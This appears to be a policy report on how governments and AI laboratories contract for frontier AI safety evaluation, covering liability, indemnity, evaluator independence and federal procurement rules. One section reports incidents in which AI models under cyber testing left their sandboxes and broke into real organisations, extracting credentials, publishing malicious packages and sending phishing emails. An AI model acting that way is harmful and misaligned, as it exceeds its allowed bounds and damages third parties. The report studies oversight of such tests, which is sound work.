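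SpaceX had problems too. One of its crew capsules exploded during a ground test in April 2019, and Crew Dragon first carried astronauts about three years later than planned. If that explosion had happened in flight with a crew on board, people would now compare the two companies very differently.

Twenty crewed flights are also too few to show that Crew Dragon is safer than the shuttle, which had two fatal disasters in 135 flights. With the same risk per flight, Crew Dragon would still have a 74 per cent chance of completing 20 flights without a disaster. There are still good engineering reasons to expect it to be safer, particularly its ability to escape from a failing rocket.

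Isaacman paid for and commanded two private flights on SpaceX's Crew Dragon and has long criticised Boeing, as the Reuters journalist Joey Roulette points out. But NASA says the investigators finished their report in November 2025, a month before he took office, so his views are unlikely to have shaped their findings. He also placed much of the blame on his own agency.

### Contracts, culture, schedules and engineering

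| | Contract and oversight | Culture and management | Schedule | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Incentives favoured cost and schedule over safety | Managers did not act on known leaks | Target of 24 flights a year | Faulty joint, inadequate testing |
| Columbia | Cuts and outsourcing weakened NASA's ability to oversee | Managers had grown used to foam strikes | February 2004 launch date | Foam broke the edge of the wing |
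| Starliner | NASA had too little data and influence over the design | Desire for two companies, dismissal of dissent | Launch always seemed close | Thrusters outside their qualified conditions |

NASA wanted all three flights to go ahead, and in each case some of its managers resisted bad news. A contractor's fee can add to the pressure to proceed, as production bonuses did at Rocky Flats, but changing the fee does not make the buyer more willing to wait. A government agency that wants several suppliers of frontier AI could, like NASA, be reluctant to reject a weaker one.

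The comparison is even weaker evidence about the effect of pricing alone, because Commercial Crew combined a fixed price with light supervision. The nuclear weapons plants had likewise combined reimbursement with light supervision. We can't tell how Boeing would have behaved at the same price with a better-informed buyer. NASA could have kept the fixed price and still demanded test data, commented on the design and required answers to its comments. It would probably have had to pay more, since companies charge for the extra work.

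The best safety argument for fixed prices is that Boeing had to pay when Starliner failed a test. That failure was obvious because the capsule did not reach the space station, but a danger that an AI evaluator misses may never be discovered.

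## Who pays when contracted work causes harm?

Boeing paid for much of the cost of Starliner's problems because it had promised NASA a working capsule at a fixed price. But contracted work can also harm people outside the contract, such as the neighbours of a nuclear plant or a company whose computers an AI model breaks into during a test. In the United States, these victims usually have to sue the contractor under state law. The government covers the contractor's liability only if a statute or the contract requires it to, and in some cases neither the government nor the contractor has to pay the victim.

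### Suing the contractor

The government has sovereign immunity, so people can sue it only where Congress has consented. The Federal Tort Claims Act gives that consent for many injuries that federal employees cause. It does not cover contractors' mistakes or decisions that involve official discretion, such as choosing a helicopter's design. An injured person therefore normally sues the contractor.

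A contractor has no immunity of its own, but it can defend itself by showing that it did what the government told it to do. The leading case on equipment is the Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, drowned when his helicopter crashed off the Virginia coast. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inwards, but the government's contract required it to open outwards. The Court decided that state law cannot hold a manufacturer liable for such a design if it meets three conditions:

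1. The government approved precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about the dangers it knew of in the specifications.

The third condition gives contractors a reason to disclose dangers, because a contractor that withholds them loses the defence. The defence generally fails if the government bought a stock model, or if the government's specifications did not mention the faulty feature.

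The Supreme Court's decision in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) made the limits clearer. Fluor was a military contractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. Its subcontractor hired Ahmad Nayeb, whom the Army had approved despite knowing about his past involvement with the Taliban. Fluor had to keep Nayeb in constant view whenever he left his work site, but it did not. In 2016 he made a bomb on the base, using tools he did not need for his job, and killed five people. Winston Hencely, a soldier who suffered brain injuries while stopping him from reaching a larger crowd, sued Fluor for negligence.

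The lower courts threw out the case because it arose from combat. The Supreme Court revived it by six votes to three because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct that Hencely complained about. Fluor may still win at trial. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026) reported that the dissenting justices feared such trials would lead courts to scrutinise military decisions. Fluor would probably argue, for example, that the Army was to blame. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that defence contractors were likely to rethink their contract pricing.

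Even a contractor that followed the government's instructions may have to go through a trial. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor “Immunity” Are Not Immediately Appealable* (2026) describes another ruling from the same year, in which the Court decided that obeying the government is a defence against liability but does not make a contractor immune from being sued. If a judge rejects the defence before trial, the contractor cannot appeal until the case ends.

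When the defence succeeds and the government is also immune, the injured person bears the whole loss. In *Contractual Indemnification of Government Contractors*, a study for a federal advisory body, Grad (1990) complained that lawmakers and courts had not always considered carefully enough whether this was fair.

### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 so that private companies would enter the nuclear industry and the public would receive compensation after an accident. The act replaced the varied indemnities that the government had negotiated with individual contractors since the Manhattan Project. The fullest account of how the act treats contractors is *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act*, which Brown (2021) prepared for a group of energy contractors.

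The Department of Energy must sign an indemnity agreement with any contractor whose work could make it liable to the public for a nuclear incident. The agreement also protects subcontractors and suppliers. After an accident, victims can bring their claims together in one federal court. If the accident is large enough to count as an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the contractor gives up certain defences, which brings the system close to no-fault compensation. The government then pays the claims.

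Congress raised the limit on those payments for the department's sites from $500 million to about $7.3 billion in 1988 and to $10 billion in 2005, with regular adjustments for inflation since. If the damage exceeds the limit, Congress has promised to review the accident and take whatever action it thinks necessary, which may not mean paying everyone in full. In 2024, Congress extended the department's authority to sign new agreements to the end of 2065.

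Victims fare much better under Price-Anderson than under the *Boyle* defence, although both protect the contractor. In a case about the Hanford plutonium site, a federal appeals court ruled that contractors cannot use the defence against nuclear claims under Price-Anderson, because the government pays the victims anyway.

The indemnity applies even if the contractor was grossly negligent. Before renewing the act in 1988, Congress considered and rejected an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. It also refused to let the government recover its payments from the contractor at fault, and rejected another accountability proposal in 2005.

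The government has paid out little so far. By the 1988 renewal, payments under the act came to about $1.5 million, including $266,000 after a reactor accident in Idaho in 1961. Over the previous thirty years, the department and its predecessors had spent $124 billion on contracts. The government later settled a lawsuit over the Feed Materials Production Center at Fernald, Ohio, for about $78 million. Brown counts only two substantial settlements in more than sixty years and concludes that the system has worked well. But low payments are limited evidence that contractors were careful, because people who live near a polluting plant may find it hard to prove what made them ill, and sixty years is a short time to judge the risk of a very rare disaster.

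### Indemnity for other dangerous work

Contractors doing dangerous work that is not nuclear can ask for an indemnity under Public Law 85-804 (the National Defense Contracts Act). It lets the Department of Defense and some other agencies indemnify contractors against unusually hazardous or nuclear risks when the work serves national defence. The agency can refuse, and if it agrees, the protection depends on how the contract defines an unusually hazardous risk.

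GAO's *Environmental Cleanup* (1994) shows how much can depend on that definition. The Department of Defense expected cleaning up a group of Army plants to cost $800 million. The Army did not know how much of this its contractors might owe, or how much of their share its indemnities would cover. In some cases it could find out only by comparing a contractor's claim with the definition in the clause. Agencies must report their use of the law to Congress every year, but the department's reports generally lacked the detail needed to judge whether an indemnity was allowable.

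The Department of Energy can also grant indemnities under its general power to make contracts. Under its current rules, set out in *General Contract Authority Indemnity*, these payments depend on Congress having provided the money. The department normally expects contractors, except those that run its laboratories and plants, to insure themselves against non-nuclear risks. If it indemnifies a fixed-price contractor against such a risk, the limit should normally match the insurance the contractor usually carries. A cost-reimbursement contractor can also charge some losses to the contract as allowable costs, up to the contract's maximum.

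### Who paid the contractors' fines?

The Department of Energy used to protect its contractors from fines as well. Under a rule it published in 1987, it paid a contractor's penalties unless they resulted from wilful misconduct or a lack of good faith by the contractor's directors, officers or supervisors. One of the department's lawyers told GAO (1989) that the department would refuse to pay only if top managers had done something worse than gross negligence, such as fraud or theft.

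Between 1983 and 1989, two of the department's contractors settled hazardous-waste cases for a total of $295,000. The department paid both settlements and another $528,639 in legal costs. Over the same period, the Department of Defense's contractors paid $888,000 to settle six cases, and that department reimbursed none of it.

Environmental regulators were then starting to pursue contractors more often, partly because they generally could not fine the department. GAO thought that reimbursing the fines weakened contractors' incentive to obey the law and recommended that the department change its policy.

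Congress had already taken a different approach to nuclear safety in 1988, when it amended the Price-Anderson Act to let the Department of Energy fine contractors while continuing to indemnify them. The statutory penalty can reach $100,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. The government still pays the victims of an accident, but the contractor can lose money for breaking the rules even if nobody is hurt. The department later used this power against Kaiser-Hill at Rocky Flats.

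However, the amendments exempted seven operators of national laboratories from penalties, including the University of California and several non-profit bodies. AT&T, a for-profit company, was exempt for its work at Sandia. Congress also told the department to decide whether to waive penalties automatically for other non-profit educational institutions, according to the Department of Energy's *Procedural Rules for DOE Nuclear Activities* (2009).

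In 2005 Congress abolished the exemptions for new contracts. The department can now fine non-profit operators, but the penalties cannot exceed the fees they receive under the contract in one year. A non-profit laboratory with a $5 million annual fee could therefore pay at most $5 million, and one with no fee would apparently pay nothing.

### Cleanup contracts and $5 billion in claims

In 1991 the Department of Energy changed its purchasing rules to make contractors responsible for many costs it had traditionally paid, according to its Office of Inspector General's *Report on Audit of Implementation of the Accountability Rule* (1994). Contractors would still recover allowable costs but would have to pay avoidable ones themselves.

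The department was less consistent in indemnifying the companies cleaning up its old weapons sites. GAO's *DOE Management* (1993) found that the department negotiated each indemnity separately, without first testing whether the contractor needed one or limiting its potential cost, and that some companies got better terms than others. By then, people had filed more than $5 billion in environmental lawsuits and claims under existing contracts, though the government may eventually have paid far less.

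GAO recommended that the department indemnify cleanup contractors only where the need was proven, limit the length and size of its commitment, and make contractors pay part of the cost of their own negligence. The department responded by requiring commercial insurance in new and renegotiated contracts whenever it was available at a reasonable price, and began revising its liability rules.

### Does indemnity make contractors careless?

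Suppose an extra precaution costs $200,000 and reduces the chance of a $30 million accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. It prevents $300,000 of harm on average, so it is worth taking. Whether the contractor gains from taking it depends on how much of the $30 million the contractor would have to pay, and on who pays for the precaution.

| Contractor's share of the accident | Average gain if it pays for the precaution | Average gain if the buyer reimburses the precaution |
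|---|---|---|
| All $30m | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| $3m, because it has no more money | −$170,000 | $30,000 |
| Nothing, because it has an indemnity | −$200,000 | $0 |

Indemnity is most dangerous under a fixed-price contract, because the contractor saves money by skipping precautions and pays for none of the resulting harm. Under cost reimbursement, an indemnified contractor gains nothing by either taking or skipping precautions, unless taking them would cost it an award fee.

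This makes GAO's idea of charging contractors for part of the damage more promising under reimbursement. If the contractor had to pay the first $1 million of damage from any accident, the precaution would save it $10,000 on average and cost it nothing. Under a fixed price, the contractor would have to pay at least $20 million of the damage before the precaution's savings covered its cost.

Defenders of indemnity reply that no competent company would accept the risk without it. GAO's *Price-Anderson Act Nuclear Accident Liability Protection* (1987) supported renewing the act because no private insurance fully covered a nuclear catastrophe and the industry would not operate without protection. Brown adds that the department might end up with less responsible contractors with too little money to be worth suing. The second row of the table supports him, since a contractor with only $3 million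 to lose has little more reason to be careful than an indemnified one.

Contractors have an interest in saying that they would refuse to work without an indemnity, and in less extreme cases an agency can test whether that is true. By June 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency had signed more than 1,000 indemnity agreements with contractors cleaning up polluted sites, mostly without limit, and nobody had made a claim. GAO judged this protection excessive, noting that some of the same contractors did similar work for states and private companies. It also wanted the agency to find a way to put bidders at a disadvantage if they asked for more protection than they needed. By 1993 the agency planned to offer an indemnity only if too few qualified companies bid and the lack of an indemnity was the reason.

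Indemnity also helps ensure that victims are paid. A company that caused a $5 billion accident would probably go bankrupt long before it had compensated everyone, however severe the law was. The 1988 amendments show that the government can compensate victims and still fine the contractor. But fines deter carelessness only if inspectors can spot it, and an agency that knows little about AI might miss it.

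### An AI test that damages an outside company

Suppose a US agency hires a small evaluator to test whether a new model can hack into computer networks. The contract requires the evaluator to keep its test machines off the internet. A technician leaves a connection open, and the model breaks into a software company's systems, much as models have done in real tests. The break-in causes $30 million in damage and lost business. The evaluator has $5 million of insurance that covers the accident and $3 million of its own money.

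The company could sue the evaluator for negligence. Working for the government would not protect the evaluator, because it broke its instructions, as Fluor did. The company might still struggle to get compensation for all its lost business, because state courts differ over when a victim can claim for purely financial losses.

The evaluator would have a better defence if the agency had approved the exact network design, including the connection, and the evaluator had built it as approved and warned the agency of the danger. But agencies use cost reimbursement mainly when they cannot specify the work in detail. An evaluator told only to use a "suitable test environment" would find it hard to argue that the government had chosen the faulty one. The freedom that helps it follow up a surprising result therefore leaves it more exposed to lawsuits. The model's developer may also be exposed if the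 company sues it and the agency was testing its standard product.

If the evaluator loses, it will want the agency to pay. The Price-Anderson Act would not help, because this is not a nuclear accident. Public Law 85-804 might help if the agency had agreed to an indemnity and the contract's definition of an unusually hazardous risk included damage by an AI model. A definition written for explosives or rocket fuel would not cover that damage.

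Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the evaluator might also be able to rely on a standard clause that has long been in the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Under it, the government reimburses a contractor for some uninsured claims by outsiders, even if the contractor was negligent, provided Congress has supplied the money. The clause covers injury and property damage, but the two sides could easily disagree about whether stolen data or a week of lost sales counts as property damage.

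The outcomes vary widely for the company, although the accident is the same in each case.

| Legal position | Insurer pays | Evaluator pays | Agency pays | Company bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator is liable and has no indemnity | $5m | $3m | $0m | $22m |
| Agency reimburses losses, with $2m left in the contract | $5m | $3m | $2m | $20m |
| Agency indemnifies everything above the insurance | $5m | $0m | $25m | $0m |
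| Evaluator's defence succeeds and the government is immune | $0m | $0m | $0m | $30m |

In the first two cases the evaluator would be ruined and the company would still bear most of the loss.

An other transaction agreement, like those the Pentagon signed with four AI companies in 2025, would leave most of this to negotiation. The standard clause on claims by outsiders would not apply automatically, so the two sides would have to decide whether the agency pays any claims, up to what amount, and whether gross negligence ends the protection. They would also have to agree on how much insurance the evaluator must carry and who pays its lawyers. Their instructions on containing the model would affect both the risk of an accident and whether the evaluator has a defence if one happens.

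Federal law generally bars the agency from promising to pay whatever an accident costs, because officials cannot commit money that Congress has not provided unless a statute such as Public Law 85-804 lets them. Because an other transaction agreement is not a standard procurement contract, the agency's lawyers would first have to decide whether that statute covers it. Under the Pentagon's fixed-amount agreements, a company that damaged somebody else's systems could recover the cost only if a specific term allowed it. The passages the department blacked out could include terms on liability.

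If the government's own testers at CAISI made the same mistake, the company would have no contractor to sue and would have to claim against the government under the Federal Tort Claims Act. It would have a better chance if the technician had ignored a mandatory instruction to keep the machines offline, because an employee has no discretion to disobey one. If officials had knowingly accepted the risk of a connection to make the test more realistic, the government could argue that this was a discretionary decision, and the company might get nothing.

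## Who is accountable when an AI laboratory hires its own evaluator?

A government agency that pays an evaluator to test a company's model usually wants to hear about any danger. An AI laboratory that hires an evaluator is paying for a test of its own model. Its engineers may be eager to know what is wrong with the model, but a bad result could delay a release or frighten investors. The laboratory also decides who does the test, what they see and often what they publish.

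In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into other organisations' computers during tests that one contractor, Irregular, ran for all four. These failures show how two companies can each leave the supervision of a test to the other. They are much weaker evidence about whether evaluators soften their findings to please a client. The best evidence on that comes from a randomised experiment with pollution auditors in India.

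### When the client is also the subject

An evaluator hired by a laboratory owes its duties to the laboratory. The public may suffer if the evaluator misses a danger, but it is not a party to the contract and cannot enforce it. The laboratory can read the whole report, while everyone else depends on what the laboratory releases.

The hope of future work can also make an evaluator timid, much as it gave Thiokol a reason to please NASA before the Challenger launch. Suppose an evaluator earns $1 million a year in profit from one laboratory and expects the work to continue for five years. If publishing a harsh report would raise the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, it would cost the evaluator $1.5 million in expected profit.

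An evaluator that takes no fee avoids this problem but still needs the laboratory's permission to examine an unreleased model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside evaluators often get little time and limited access to models and information. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Laboratories can also turn away government testers. According to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* (2026), Anthropic reportedly withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AI Security Institute, the first time it had excluded the institute from pre-release testing.

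### The tests that Irregular ran

Irregular is a start-up in Tel Aviv that tests how well AI models can hack. Its investors valued it at $450 million in September 2025. The tests that went wrong were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional company's network.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account. Irregular supplied the test environments, including a fictional target whose name matched a real website. Anthropic told its model, Claude, that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding between the two companies. In some runs, Claude could not reach its target inside the exercise and attacked real systems it found on the internet.

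Claude gained access to the systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, it reached a database and extracted credentials. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside computers. As developers often do for such tests, Anthropic had left off the filters and monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse of released models. This made it especially important to keep the test machines offline.

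The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and neither company noticed until late July. Anthropic lists several precautions that could have helped: checking every route to the internet before the tests, watching the logs during them, and reading the records more thoroughly afterwards. It thinks both companies could have done more, but it does not say which of them was supposed to make sure the machines were offline. Each may have assumed the other had done it.

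### Who told the victims, and when?

Irregular's clients learned of the problem because of an unrelated accident. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a different test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 23 July, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By 24 July, it had found all three incidents.

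| | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations breached | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| When the tests took place | From April | Not stated | May |
| How the laboratory found out | Its own review | Irregular told it | Irregular told it at the end of July |
| When the victims found out | Two on 27 July; Anthropic was still trying to reach the third on 30 July | Not stated | By 18 September |
| Public disclosure | 30 July | 5 August | 18 September |

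The Meta entries come from Hamit's *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (2026), which also reports that OpenAI disclosed a similar break-in during one of Irregular's tests on 4 August.

The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins and might never have known about them without its review. Even a large penalty for careless supervision has little effect when the chance of detection is so small.

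Google took longest to tell the public. It disclosed the incidents only after The Wall Street Journal contacted it, about seven weeks after it heard from Irregular, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL's Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*. Google said it had notified the three companies and federal authorities, and saw no need for a public statement because its Gemini model had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified a company as real. Google compared the incidents to a "bug bounty", in which companies invite researchers to find and report security flaws, but these three companies had not given permission for Gemini to test their systems.

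Irregular could have made the wider problem public much earlier. In August, The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reported that the company would not say whether the problem had affected clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. By then Irregular had told Google. It may have owed Google confidentiality, as is common in security testing. Still, the one company that knew about all the incidents would not discuss them, and each laboratory could decide whether to disclose its own.

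### What each company said about responsibility

Meta and OpenAI blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Anthropic accepted part of the blame and said it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Google's head of security engineering said that in this case "the model acted appropriately". Irregular blamed human error for the overlapping name and said the internet access was unintentional, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). The company said it had fixed the known issues and added safeguards.

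Meta's explanation may be accurate, but it is incomplete. A laboratory that hands an unreleased model to a contractor can ask for proof that the test machines are offline, and it can read the logs. Anthropic found its own incidents within two days of starting to look for them.

Neither Anthropic's account nor the reported statements by Irregular, Meta and Google include the payment terms, which would show whether extra supervision came out of Irregular's profit. But checking an internet connection costs little compared with a break-in at an outside company, so the form of payment probably matters less than a clear instruction about who should check the connection.

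It is also unclear who will pay for the damage. Neither Irregular nor any of the three laboratories answered The Record's questions about legal action by the victims or contact from the police. Because these were private tests, the companies could not argue in their defense that they had followed a government's specifications. An indemnity between Irregular and a laboratory could settle which of them ultimately pays, but it would not normally stop a victim from suing either one.

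Irregular seems to have kept some of its clients' trust. Anthropic said it looked forward to more joint work on security, and Google worked with Irregular on changes to its testing. Four of the largest AI developers use Irregular, which suggests that it would be hard to replace.

Using a public evaluator would not have removed the danger. The Record also describes a test in which the AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the internet, and the model planted malicious code in a real software project and sent phishing emails to real developers.

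### How evaluators are funded, and what they may publish

METR, a non-profit, tests frontier models and reviews developers' risk reports. It takes no money from AI companies, although it uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models. Its income comes mainly from foundations and other donors, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it can afford to refuse a laboratory's terms. But it could not do much of its work if every laboratory denied it access.

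METR's rules on donations seem to have become stricter. Its website rules out donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Barnes, who founded METR, said in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it was open to such donations if the donors were not senior decision-makers and the donations made up less than half of its funding. She was presumably describing an older policy. She also named free access to models as a source of conflicting incentives. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

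Evaluators can also become dependent on donors. Epoch AI's *Funders* shows that the non-profit, which measures AI progress, received $22.7 million from the charitable funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Epoch discloses the larger donations it receives, so readers can at least take them into account.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised similar access. The two companies then sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to a Reuters report in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic later softened its position, and on 15 October it announced three levels of access:

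- Evaluators at the first level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, is at this level.
- Those at the second level get more information. They can publish without approval, but Anthropic can remove some passages.
- The third level adds access similar to an employee's. METR has six people working on these terms, with desks, company computers and most of the internal systems that Anthropic's own risk assessors use.

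Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that both sides agreed on in advance, and METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR's team normally cannot see how the models are designed, because Anthropic fears leaks from evaluators who also work with other companies.

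Redactions can still leave readers with little to check. On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The public learned that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, but could not verify much of the reasoning.

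Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. The concern is reasonable but also suits the company, and outsiders cannot judge how many of the cuts it justifies. The redacted report is also not a test of the October terms, because it came from a separate project in which Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public.

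### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat requires certain industrial plants to have their pollution audited every year. Traditionally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, much as an AI laboratory does. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

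They divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, the researchers made several changes at once over two years:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

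The researchers also had technicians repeat the pollution measurements at plants under the old system to check the auditors' reports. The auditors reported that about 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the repeated measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' false readings fell just below the limit.

Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly when the plant did not pay them. This suggests that incentives, rather than a few dishonest auditors, explain the difference. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut it most.

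This is strong evidence that auditors who depend on the companies they audit can become seriously unreliable, and that better incentives can change what they report. Random assignment and central payment made the auditors independent of the plants, and repeated measurements made lying risky, but the evidence doesn't show which change mattered most. A reform that adopts only one of them might achieve much less.

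An AI model also differs from a factory chimney in how others can check an evaluator's work. Technicians can measure a chimney's pollutant again with standard equipment and compare the result with a legal limit. A careless search for dangers in a model leaves no false reading that a second measurement could catch. Somebody could instead test the evaluator by giving it a model with a known hidden fault and seeing whether it finds the fault.

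Gujarat also had many auditors who could do much the same job. AI laboratories have only a few qualified evaluators, and random assignment would sometimes send them one that also works for a rival. Anthropic already limits what METR can see, partly for this reason. Paying evaluators from a central pool would be easier to copy because it doesn't require many evaluators or an agreed measure of danger.

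### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

None of the arrangements that laboratories have offered so far goes as far as the one in Gujarat.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular's cyber tests | The laboratory | The laboratory, on undisclosed terms | The laboratory |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
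| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, from donations | Anthropic |
| White House accord | The developer | Presumably the developer | The developer |
| Reformed audits in Gujarat | A random draw | A central pool | Not the plant |

The last column rests on the assumption that a laboratory can end voluntary work by withdrawing access. The evaluator could also quit, and might do so publicly. If a laboratory expelled METR a month before an important release, people would expect it to explain why, given its public promises. This gives METR a little protection that a private contractor like Irregular lacks.

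Anthropic defends embedded evaluators by comparing them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank does not choose its examiners and cannot dismiss them, and they work for an authority that can order the bank to change. METR can publish a warning but cannot stop a training run.

The consulting company Accenture has a more obvious conflict of interest. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly. Accenture already had a partnership with Anthropic to help large companies use Claude, so it could lose consulting work as well as its evaluation fee if it wrote a damaging report. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent".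 They said evaluators should not have other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies or accept payment that depends on their findings.

In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), both companies say they expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up embedded evaluation. Anthropic says that it remains responsible for the safety of its models, and that in the long term funding for evaluators should come from "pooled or government sources". A pool would bring the arrangement closer to the Gujarat system, provided the laboratories that paid into it did not also control who received the money.

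In September 2026, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and promised to use independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. It is voluntary, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). If the board committee chose the auditor, the managers who want to release the model would at least not make that choice. Listed companies choose their financial auditors in a similar way, although the company still pays the auditor.

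### State audit laws

Illinois's SB 315 makes outside audits a legal requirement, which a voluntary accord cannot do. That would stop a developer from ending scrutiny altogether when it dislikes the results. But a developer that hires its own auditor can still look for a lenient one and replace one that causes trouble. Plants under Gujarat's old system were also legally required to undergo audits, yet most of those that broke the particulate limit got a clean report.

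California's SB 813, in its 2025 form, would let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would get some protection if injured people sued them. The attorney general could withdraw approval from a body that did its job badly, a power no one has over METR or Accenture. But developers would choose which approved body to use, and bodies that depended on their fees could compete by being easy to satisfy. A careless certificate might then make it harder for a victim to win compensation.

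AB 1405, another California bill, focuses on the auditors. Its 2025 version would require them to register with a state agency and would let people report their misconduct. A register could help a laboratory's staff or a victim complain about an auditor that ignored obvious problems. It would not change who chooses or pays the auditor, and the state would still need someone who can tell a poor AI audit from a good one.

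## What should a government contract for frontier AI safety work say?

An American agency can still reimburse a contractor's costs for frontier AI safety work, although an April 2026 presidential order made fixed prices the default. Most safety research is probably exempt from the order's extra approvals. It is harder to write terms that make a contractor look for dangers and report them, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that an agency may not want such terms.

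### Executive Order 14402 and its research exemption

President Trump signed the order on 30 April 2026. The White House complained that cost-reimbursement contracts give contractors little reason to control costs, and that agencies had committed about $120 billion to reimbursed consulting in fiscal year 2024. Under the order, contracting officers must justify any contract without a fixed price in writing to the head of the agency. If the contract is above a certain value, the agency head must also approve it.

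| Agency | Approval needed above |
|---|---|
| Department of Defense | $100m |
| NASA | $35m |
| Department of Homeland Security | $25m |
| All others | $10m |

Agency heads can delegate this approval only to political appointees. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2026) objects that career officials have generally made such decisions, partly to keep politics out of them. An appointee who wants an AI project to go ahead might be reluctant to approve an open-ended search for its dangers.

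The order exempts contracts from this approval if they "involve research and development or pre-production development for major systems acquisition". A major system is a large programme such as a new aircraft. If the last four words apply to everything before them, research on deceptive AI models would be exempt only as part of such a programme. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* supports this narrow reading, because it mentions only research and development "for major systems acquisition". But the order's statement of purpose treats research as a separate case.

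The guidance that followed in June settles the question for now. Rhodes and colleagues list research and development contracts as one exception and pre-production development for a major system as another, citing a different part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation for each. AI safety research therefore does not need a connection to a major system. The final rule could change this, since the government plans to ask for public comment first.

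The exemption probably covers an attempt to invent a new way to detect deception, but not another run of an existing test suite. Even for work that isn't exempt, the guidance requires a justification only for contracts at or above the thresholds, whereas the order requires one at any value. The threshold is $10 million for the Department of Commerce, which includes CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. CAISI's contracts would rarely reach that threshold, because the centre receives $10 million in a year.

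An agency cannot avoid the requirement by calling a study "fixed price" when it pays for a set amount of effort, because the guidance treats such contracts like cost-reimbursement contracts. It can pay a fixed price plus a safety incentive without a justification, as long as the incentive depends only on factors other than cost. Even for exempt research, the contracting officer must record why reimbursement is appropriate, whether the agency has enough staff to manage it, and how later contracts could move to firm fixed prices.

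There is little evidence that the new default will improve results. According to the National Law Review's *Is This the End of Cost-Type Contracting?* (2026), the Department of Defense raised spending on fixed-price incentive contracts for major weapons from $1.3 billion in fiscal year 2010 to $32 billion in 2019, but never formally assessed whether cost and schedule performance improved. Congress ordered a similar preference for fixed prices in its defence law for 2017. The department loosened it in 2022, after Congress recognised that fixed prices might not suit every purchase.

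### A different contract for each task

| Task | Form of contract | What the contractor must do to be paid | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable test suite | Firm fixed price per test | Deliver complete logs of specified runs | Rushed or invented runs |
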